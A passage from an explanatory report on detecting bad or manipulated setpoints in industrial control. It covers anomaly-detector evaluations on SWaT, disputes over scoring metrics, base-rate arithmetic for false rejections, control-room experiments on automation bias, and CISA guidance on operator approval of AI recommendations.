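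When Cárdenas and colleagues cut the thresholds to a tenth, the three sensors produced 61, 106 and 53 false alarms, or roughly one every eight days combined. After each alarm, the control system replaced the suspect reading with the model's estimate. Pressure in these runs peaked at 2,794 kPa, compared with 2,757 kPa in runs without false alarms, so the false alarms did this plant little harm. Cárdenas and colleagues still regard the automatic response as a stopgap until a person has investigated, and warn that a false alarm could be expensive in other plants.

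A simulated reactor is also an easy case for a detector. Cárdenas and colleagues call theirs well behaved because it stays close to their linear model even when disturbed. Real equipment can drift away from such a model as it wears and gets dirty.

Wolsing and colleagues tested GeCo on a different recording of the Tennessee Eastman process. It detected all five manipulations immediately and raised no false alarms in 6.7 hours. The test was too short to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a detector that averaged one false alarm every two and a quarter hours would still have about a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

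### Crediting a whole event for one detected moment

Published scores for SWaT are often much higher than those in the table, and many are not comparable with them. The most disputed scoring rule, point adjustment, counts every moment of a manipulation as detected if the detector flags just one. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) gives the original reasoning, that an operator who receives one alarm can examine the period around it and find the rest. This is reasonable for counting events, but researchers then calculate precision and recall from the adjusted seconds.

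In a hypothetical recording of 10,000 seconds, one manipulation lasts 1,000 seconds. A useless detector that flags each second at random with a probability of 1% would flag, on average, 10 seconds during the manipulation and 90 outside it.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without adjustment | 10% | 1% | 2% |
| With point adjustment | 92% | 100% | 96% |

F1, a common summary score, combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The adjustment raises the number of correct seconds from 10 to 1,000 but leaves the number of wrong ones at 90. The effect grows with the length of the event, and one event in SWaT lasted ten hours. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that random guessing can score higher than the leading detectors under this rule.

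Researchers have proposed many repairs. One gives credit only if the alarm comes within a set time after the start of the event, and another requires the detector to flag a minimum share of it. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) subtracts the score *E* that a random detector would get:

adjusted score = (*V* − *E*) / (*V*_max − *E*)

If a random detector scores 0.90 and a real one 0.95, out of a possible 1, the adjusted score is only 0.5.

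The replacement scores also have problems. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, tested several on six collections of recordings, though not on SWaT. None was easily inflated by a single run of a random detector. When Lyu kept the best of several random runs, some scores rose steeply, and one, affiliation F1, did so after only three runs. Lamberts and colleagues had already found that, on SWaT, affiliation F1 ranked a detector that raised alarms by coin toss above PASAD and TABOR.

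### Other reasons why scores don't compare

Accuracy, the share of seconds that a detector labels correctly, can be high even when the detector catches nothing. Manipulations take up 12% of the SWaT test recording, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 88% accurate.

Researchers also change the test. *PhaseNet++* (2026) rejects point adjustment but cuts the recording into short windows and mixes 2,080 normal ones with 546 from the manipulated period, which makes 21% of the test abnormal instead of 12%. For a detector that catches 80% of abnormal cases and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones, this change alone would raise precision from about 92% to 95%. *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026) labels a whole window abnormal if any moment in it is, and reports an F1 of 89%. *Ti-iLSTM* (2026) compares its F1 of about 98% with other groups' 88% and 94%, although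 it used 10 of the plant's 51 measurements while the others used all of them, and window lengths differed in at least one case. Any of these detectors may be good, but these scores can't be used to rank them.

Published results can also be hard to repeat. The developers of the detector Invariant reported that it found every manipulation in a recording from WADI, a water-distribution test plant. Wolsing and colleagues ran a reimplementation on the same recording, and it found 6 of the 14 manipulations.

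Lamberts and colleagues reviewed 609 papers on intrusion detection in industrial plants and found 186 different metrics. On average, a paper used 1.3 datasets and compared its detector with 0.5 others. Three years later, *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026) found that most studies still score a detector on each moment separately, and that few measure how long it takes to raise the alarm. When a tank is about to overflow, that delay may matter more than the F1 score.

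### Re-evaluations in 2026

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, re-examined GeCo and four neural-network detectors without point adjustment. They converted each detector's prediction errors to a common score and set the alarm threshold to flag 1% of the time in the normal training records. They then applied that threshold to the normal periods of the four-day SWaT test.

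GeCo's threshold flagged 1.3% of that time, close to the intended figure, while those for the four neural networks flagged between 78% and 80%. Evidently, either the plant had changed between the two parts of the recording or the networks had learned its first week too exactly. Shi and colleagues could not identify a physical cause. Some of these detectors still usually scored manipulated moments higher than normal ones, so a detector could have a respectable published ranking score even though its alarm was on most of the time.

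Recalculating the threshold from the previous hours helped in some cases. For one of the networks, it cut false alarms to 3.3% of normal time, while the alarm still covered 71% of the manipulated time. For another, false alarms still took up 10.4% of normal time, and the alarm covered only 16% of the manipulated time. Shi and colleagues also tried updating the detectors' model of normal operation during the test. Across three test plants, this improved four of the fifteen combinations of detector and plant and worsened the other eleven. They recommend updating the model only where a preliminary test indicates that the old one no longer fits.

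Good performance in a simulation is a poor guide to performance on real equipment. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, compared 11 detectors on a simulated chemical process and on a real facility that circulates hot liquid sodium. Each detector was limited to 0.1% false positives. In the simulation, the classical statistical detectors caught everything in six of the seven kinds of disturbance. On the real plant's data, detection rates fell by amounts that varied between detectors, and the neural networks did worst.

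Help Net Security's *ICS intrusion detection has blind spots that complicate plant security* reports that a detector based on a language model also performed poorly in a test at RWTH Aachen University. Monitoring the whole SWaT plant took more memory than the computer's 96 GB. When the researchers gave the detector one part of the plant at a time, it raised alarms almost constantly for most parts.

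### A hundred good setpoints blocked for each bad one

Manipulations take up an eighth of the SWaT test, but bad setpoints are presumably much rarer in a working plant. Suppose an optimizer sends 288 setpoints a day, one in 10,000 is bad, and the local check rejects 1% of the good ones. A bad setpoint then arrives about every 35 days, and in that time the check rejects about 100 of the 9,999 good ones. Even if the check caught every bad setpoint, about 99% of its rejections would be false alarms.

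In general, the share of rejections that are correct is

*p* · *d* / (*p* · *d* + (1 − *p*) · *f*)

where *p* is the share of setpoints that are bad, *d* is the share of bad ones that the check catches and *f* is the false-rejection rate. If *p* is 1 in 10,000 and *d* is 80%, *f* has to fall to about 0.008% before half of the rejections are correct.

GeCo's precision and recall on SWaT imply that its alarm was wrongly on for about 0.6% of normal time. By the same formula, its precision would drop from 94.8% to about 1.3% if only one second in 10,000 were manipulated. This estimate is probably too low, because GeCo raised only four separate false alarms, and much of the 0.6% may come from correct alarms that stayed on a little too long.

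The next table shows how raising the threshold reduces false rejections but increases misses. The figures are for a hypothetical check that gives every setpoint a suspicion score and rejects those above the threshold. The scores of good setpoints follow a bell curve, and those of bad setpoints follow the same curve shifted up by four standard deviations. About 105,000 setpoints arrive each year, and 10.5 of them are bad.

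| False-rejection rate | Good setpoints blocked per year | Bad setpoints caught | Bad setpoints missed | Share of rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,051 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 105 | 8.6 | 1.9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10.5 | 6.4 | 4.1 | 38% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 80% |

The best row depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Moving from the first row to the second avoids about 946 false rejections a year but lets through 1.4 more bad setpoints, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 670 false rejections. If a rejection means that a chiller keeps its old setpoint for five minutes, the first row may well be the right choice, because losing about 1% of the optimizer's savings is minor compared with damaging a compressor.

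False alarms matter more if a person has to investigate each rejection. Three a day for one setpoint may be tolerable, but a plant with 12 such setpoints would have about 35, and the operators would soon expect every alarm to be false. One solution is for the site to use two thresholds, automatically rejecting and logging values at the 1% level but calling an operator only at the 0.01% level.

Choosing a row also assumes that the threshold will produce the false-rejection rate it was set for. Shi and colleagues set a threshold for a rate of 0.5% on recordings from HAI, another test plant, but got 2.19% in the test. At 105,000 setpoints a year, that would mean about 2,300 blocked setpoints instead of about 530. A site can measure this rate without any bad setpoints by running the check for a few months on an optimizer that works well and counting the rejections. Measuring the miss rate is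 much harder because, at one bad setpoint every 35 days, a year's log would contain only about ten bad setpoints.

### From false readings to an optimizer's honest errors

The results carry over best to faulty sensors. A level gauge that sticks or jumps contradicts the tank balance in the same way as a falsified one, and the check doesn't depend on whether the error is deliberate.

These test-plant results carry over poorly to bad setpoints from a wrong model. If an optimizer sets the chilled water to 50°F on a humid day and the chiller delivers it, all the readings agree with each other and with the laws of physics, so a detector that looks for contradictions finds none.

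The researchers at SWaT also chose their manipulations to disturb the plant, for example by making a tank overflow or damaging a pump. Honest errors may more often waste a few percent of the energy, so a recall of 79% on the manipulations is weak evidence of how well detectors catch honest errors. Lamberts and colleagues left wear and human mistakes out of their review because they treat faults as a separate subject from attacks.

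False alarms could be more frequent with an optimizer than in the tests, because a detector learns from records of normal operation and an optimizer is meant to run the plant differently. For example, a detector trained on earlier winters might have raised an alarm whenever Google's optimizer made unusually cold water. Engineers could retrain the detector on records of the optimizer's own operation, but it would then treat any recurring mistakes in those records as normal.

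## Operators who approve recommendations: control-room experiments

One reason to have an operator approve an optimizer's setpoints is that the operator may know things that aren't in a detector's sensor readings, such as that a pump sounds wrong or that a building will be unusually full tonight. Approval protects the plant only if the operator notices bad setpoints. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a computer's advice without properly weighing other available information. Psychologists have measured it in simulated control rooms by having a normally reliable aid give wrong advice.

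### Running a life-support system with an aid

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system automatically keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range until a part fails, for example when a valve sticks open. An alarm then turns red and a timer starts. The operator has to find the cause and order the right repair. A repair takes 60 seconds, and the alarm stays red if the operator ordered the wrong one.

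The readings that reveal the cause are hidden until the operator clicks on them, and each stays visible for ten seconds. Two to four readings are enough to diagnose most faults. The hardest faults also require the operator to intervene in the system and watch the response.

In the first experiment, 56 engineering students trained on the system, passed a test and were divided into four groups of 14. One group worked without help, and the other three had an aid that named the cause of each fault. For one of these three groups the aid also listed the necessary actions, and for another it carried them out once the participant confirmed. This last version most closely resembles operator confirmation of a setpoint. The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was not perfectly reliable and warned them to check its diagnosis before ordering a repair.

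The aid named the right cause for 18 faults in a row. For the 19th, it named the wrong one.

| Group | Participants who got the 19th fault wrong |
|---|---|
| No aid | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and list of actions | 7 of 14 |
| Diagnosis and automatic repair after confirmation | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, so the group's miss rate as a check on the aid was 43%. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 58%. The group's false-rejection rate was close to zero, because they diagnosed almost all of the other 18 faults correctly.

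The aid still reduced the total number of mistakes, even though participants were poor at catching its errors. Participants without an aid got about 9% of the ordinary faults wrong, or roughly 1.7 mistakes per person over the 19 faults, compared with about 0.4 for those with one.

### Looking without noticing

Of the 18 people who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to discover the mistake. Participants who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis. Those who followed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

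In the second experiment, 88 students used the version of the aid that waits for confirmation. At the end of the session it gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as a participant accepted or rejected it, the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the participant had seen. Eleven people accepted the diagnosis. Six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but four could not correctly recall what the readings showed, including three who remembered a normal flow of nitrogen when the flow had been far too low. Only one person had understood that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he followed it anyway.

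*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form, in which people do not consult easily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the computer anyway. The four students who looked without noticing do not fit either description well. Their mistake would also be hard to catch in an audit of approvals, because a log would show that they had opened all the right screens.

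### From a diagnosis to a setpoint

In AutoCAMS, a few readings are usually enough to tell whether a diagnosis is right, but an operator checking a setpoint has to predict its effects. For example, if an optimizer recommends raising the chilled water from 45 to 50°F, no current reading can show whether the building will become too damp. An optimizer's subtler errors are therefore probably harder to catch than the wrong diagnosis in AutoCAMS. A jump as extreme as the one the operator at Oldsmar reversed is much easier to catch.

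The students also had two advantages over an operator who approves setpoints. They knew from an alarm that something was wrong, whereas most setpoints arrive while the plant is running normally. They also soon saw from the red light when a repair was wrong. An operator may never find out that a setpoint wastes electricity, and so may not learn to distrust the optimizer.

The same lapses of attention probably occur when operators approve setpoints, since they concern how people read a display rather than the kind of advice they receive. The pace is also similar, since faults occurred about every seven minutes in AutoCAMS and many optimizers issue a new setpoint every five minutes.

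It is unclear whether people follow recommended actions more readily than diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment by Sarter and Schroeder with pilots whose aircraft were icing up. One aid identified where the ice was forming, and another also recommended a response. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the drop was larger with the second aid. The three AutoCAMS groups showed no such difference, but they were small. Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same basic pattern in simulated air traffic control, where aided people were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right and made more errors when it was wrong.

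### AI advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested advice that included setpoints. Their 48 participants, mostly students, ran a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol. All had on-screen procedures, and 25 also had a panel with suggestions from an AI system.

In one scenario, the automatic control of the nitrogen flow into a methanol tank fails and the pressure drops. A model based on the plant's physical equations gives a recommended range of 4 to 7 cubic metres per hour, and a separate learning controller calculates an exact value, 5.6. The panel displays the exact value only if it lies within the model's range, and otherwise displays the range alone. The operator then enters the setpoint by hand.

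With the panel, participants took manual control of the nitrogen after 107 seconds on average, compared with 276 seconds without it. In a scenario where the main nitrogen supply failed, they reacted in 63 seconds with the panel and 267 without it. When a reactor was overheating and alarms flooded the screen, the difference was not statistically significant.

The faster group seemed to understand the plant less well. It scored lower on questions asked during the runs, although the groups did not differ on a questionnaire afterwards. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suspect over-reliance on the AI and recommend using the ordinary procedures whenever there is time. They also conclude that the panel reduced workload, but this is less certain because only frustration was clearly lower, and the groups did not differ significantly on the overall workload index.

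Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking with the same simulator in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*. Some participants relied on the AI panel alone, some ignored it and followed the procedures, and some compared the two. Averaged over the scenarios, the groups with and without AI recovered the plant about equally well. Overall performance was higher without AI, whereas Mietkiewicz and colleagues reported better overall performance with it.

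Neither study shows whether operators would catch a bad setpoint. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's values as optimal and counted any departure from them as an error, so a participant who copied every number without thinking would have received a perfect score. The closest case to bad advice was the overheating scenario, in which the first suggested adjustment could not fix the fault and the operator had to call a supervisor.

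Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, compared four groups of 23 people on this simulator. The first group had basic equipment, the second had alarm filtering, the third had filtering and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had both of these plus AI advice. This design can separate the effect of the AI from that of a better screen. Amazu and colleagues also searched ordinary plant logs for signs that an operator was about to fail, such as slow reactions or the number of screens opened, and found some measures that helped predict the outcome. A plant could monitor its approvals in a similar way. Judging by AutoCAMS, the time spent on each reading would be more revealing than the number of readings opened.

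### What makes approval more reliable

People who used the AutoCAMS aid took 21 to 28 seconds on average to deal with a diagnosis. An operator who has to approve 12 setpoints every five minutes has at most 25 seconds for each, and only if there is no other work to do. The people who caught the wrong diagnosis took longer over the readings than those who missed it, but the experimenters did not vary the time available, so they did not show that time pressure causes misses.

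In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Both experts and beginners did this, and simple practice did not eliminate it. The effort of checking also matters. AutoCAMS participants opened 98% of the necessary readings for the simplest faults but completed only 91% of the necessary steps for the hardest. Those whose aid did the repairs tended to skip the test interventions. Displaying the relevant readings next to a recommended setpoint would reduce this effort but would not ensure that operators pay attention to them.

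Seeing the aid fail had the clearest effect. In the second AutoCAMS experiment, half of the participants saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. All participants then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final diagnosis that was wrong.

| | Followed the wrong diagnosis after 5 correct ones | After 20 correct ones |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier mistake | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
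| One earlier mistake | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Seeing the aid make a mistake earlier reduced the miss rate from about 20% to 5%. Everyone had received a warning, but seeing the aid fail was evidently more persuasive. Participants gradually regained their trust in the aid but kept checking it thoroughly.

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people less careful in this experiment, although Onnasch (2013) attributes over-reliance partly to long periods in which automation works properly. The longer run lasted about two hours, whereas an operator might see an optimizer work well for a year. The effect of one early mistake might also fade over that year.

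There is less evidence on whether showing the reason for a recommendation or its predicted effect helps operators. In the formaldehyde experiments, participants who found the AI easier to understand also had a better grasp of the plant, but this is only a correlation. Mietkiewicz and colleagues propose, but have not yet tested, a "What If" display that would show the likely result of following the advice. Such a display could mislead operators if its prediction came from the optimizer's own model, because an error in that model could produce both a bad setpoint and a reassuring forecast.

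The approval step also needs a rule for what happens when the operator does not respond. At Daesan, a setpoint took effect unless an operator objected within 15 minutes, so a bad setpoint could go through while the operator was busy elsewhere. Requiring explicit approval prevents this, but a good setpoint is then lost if the operator is too busy to approve it. For routine savings, losing a good setpoint usually does less harm than applying a bad one.

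Operators may check more carefully when an automated aid acts on its own unless they veto it. Manzey and colleagues discuss a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, also with a simulated life-support system, in which the most automated aid worked this way. People with that aid spent more time checking diagnoses than people who received only advice. In the later AutoCAMS experiment, people whose aid waited for confirmation accepted its diagnoses faster than the other groups did. One explanation is that confirming quickly started the repair sooner, whereas the veto period had a fixed length, so hurrying gained nothing. Differences in time pressure and practice make the 2002 result hard to interpret. A plant could combine the advantages of both rules by requiring explicit approval but applying the setpoint only after a fixed wait.

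### The joint guidance of December 2025

CISA and its partner agencies favour human oversight but warn about its weaknesses. They hold people ultimately responsible for plant safety and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where AI only makes recommendations, they suggest that operators and engineers handle them through the plant's existing change-approval procedure. They advise more caution where AI acts on the controls directly, because a problem can grow before anyone notices it. Safety thresholds or readings from other sensors can then determine when a person has to step in.

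The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. They advise plants to decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before they stop using it, and to include the steps for bypassing it in their emergency procedures.

CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may overlook what it overlooks and lose the skill to run equipment by hand. It recommends training them to verify the AI's output with other instruments or their own senses. The AutoCAMS experiments provide modest evidence of lost skill. When the experimenters switched off the aid for the last part of the first experiment, participants who had done the repairs themselves controlled the oxygen better than they had at the start, while those whose aid had done the repairs controlled it slightly worse. None of the groups became worse at diagnosing faults.

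CISA also encourages plants to try tools that explain an AI system's decisions, but considers it an open question whether these tools are good enough for industrial control. Its guidance does not specify how many approvals one operator can handle or how to keep operators from approving recommendations out of habit.

### Acceptance rates

Experiments last only hours, so records from working plants would be valuable. However, the published accounts of the optimizers at Google, Daesan and Borealis do not include how many recommendations operators refused.

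An acceptance rate alone would show little about how well operators check setpoints. If one setpoint in 10,000 is bad, an operator who catches every bad one and approves the rest accepts 99.99%, while an operator who approves everything without looking accepts 100%. A low rate may mean that the optimizer is poor or that operators reject good setpoints out of habit.

A plant could directly estimate how often its operators approve bad setpoints by occasionally inserting one as a test, with software that prevents it from reaching the controller. Each one they approve by mistake would also give them the experience of failure that helped in AutoCAMS. The estimate would be too low if operators learned to recognize the tests or if engineers inserted only obvious errors.

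### Approving everything or only the doubtful cases

Having operators confirm recommendations can help because some facts are known only to people, such as the thick paste in the mixing vessel. But the work soon becomes routine. Google's operators found vetting every recommendation too laborious, and almost half of the AutoCAMS participants with an aid approved a mistake on their second day with the system.

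The balance depends largely on how many setpoints reach the operator. The next table continues the hypothetical example of a plant that receives 105,000 setpoints a year, 10.5 of them bad. Operators are assumed to approve all good setpoints and miss either 43% of bad ones, as in the first AutoCAMS experiment, or 5%, as in the second after an earlier failure.

| Arrangement | Decisions per day | Bad setpoints applied per year | Good setpoints blocked per year |
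|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic check with 0.1% false rejections | 0 | 1.9 | 105 |
| The same check, and an operator approves whatever passes | 288 | 0.8 | 105 |
| Check that flags 1% of good setpoints, and an operator decides on those flagged (43% missed) | 3 | 4.8 | 0 |
| The same, with a more careful operator (5% missed) | 3 | 1.0 | 0 |

Having an operator approve every setpoint that passes the automatic check would prevent about one bad setpoint a year. At 25 seconds each, the approvals would take about 730 hours a year. The estimate of one bad setpoint prevented is optimistic, because bad setpoints that pass an automatic check tend to look normal, and no participant in the AutoCAMS experiments had to make 288 decisions a day.

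In the third row, the operator does more harm than good if bad setpoints are costly, because the flagged values include ten bad ones that automatic rejection would have stopped. The fourth row is much better, and with only three decisions a day, an operator could spend several minutes on each. But an operator who sees only flagged setpoints will miss one that looks normal but is wrong for the paste in the vessel. To catch those cases, the plant needs to display the setpoints in force and let operators refuse one or switch off the optimizer at any time.
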